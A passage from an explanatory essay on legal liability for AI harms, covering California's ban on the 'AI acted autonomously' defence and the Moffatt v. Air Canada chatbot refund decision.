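Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section began as bill AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) gives her reasons for proposing it, including cases in which she says AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

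The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It does not make anybody liable. An injured person still has to win under the ordinary rules, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

This leaves part of Matthias's argument available in court. The maker of the careful buyer could not use the defence that the agent bought the heaters by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the purchase, because that claim is about what people knew and not about the agent's independence. The test results would make it hard to believe. The school might have a better case if its supplier of AI agents had never shown it those results, and both could point to the company that sold the unsafe heaters.

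### A chatbot's promise of a refund

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. It linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

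In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

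Rivers did not apply strict liability. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that:

- the airline owed its customer a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it had been negligent in making the statement;
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it;
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The award seems to be $20 too low because of two slips in the arithmetic. The decision puts the total that Moffatt paid $10 too low and the reduced fare to Toronto $10 too high.)

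Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers decided the case without knowing whether the chatbot sampled its answers or always gave the same one, or whether a person had written the sentence about 90 days. If an employee wrote it, it was an ordinary website mistake, but if a language model generated it, nobody had specified the promise. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees the decision as a small step beyond earlier law, which dealt mainly with tools that people programmed in advance.

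The case is a weak guide to harder cases. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the airline hardly explained its argument. Because the claim required proof of negligence, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully and found almost no errors might have a better defence. Rivers did not discuss how much testing would have been enough.

Even so, he did not need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent. Air Canada would have been responsible for a careless sentence on a static page, which has no autonomy. It would also have been responsible for a careless answer from an employee, because companies normally have to answer for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work, even though employees are moral agents with as much autonomy as anyone. The airline therefore owed Moffatt the money however much autonomy the chatbot had.
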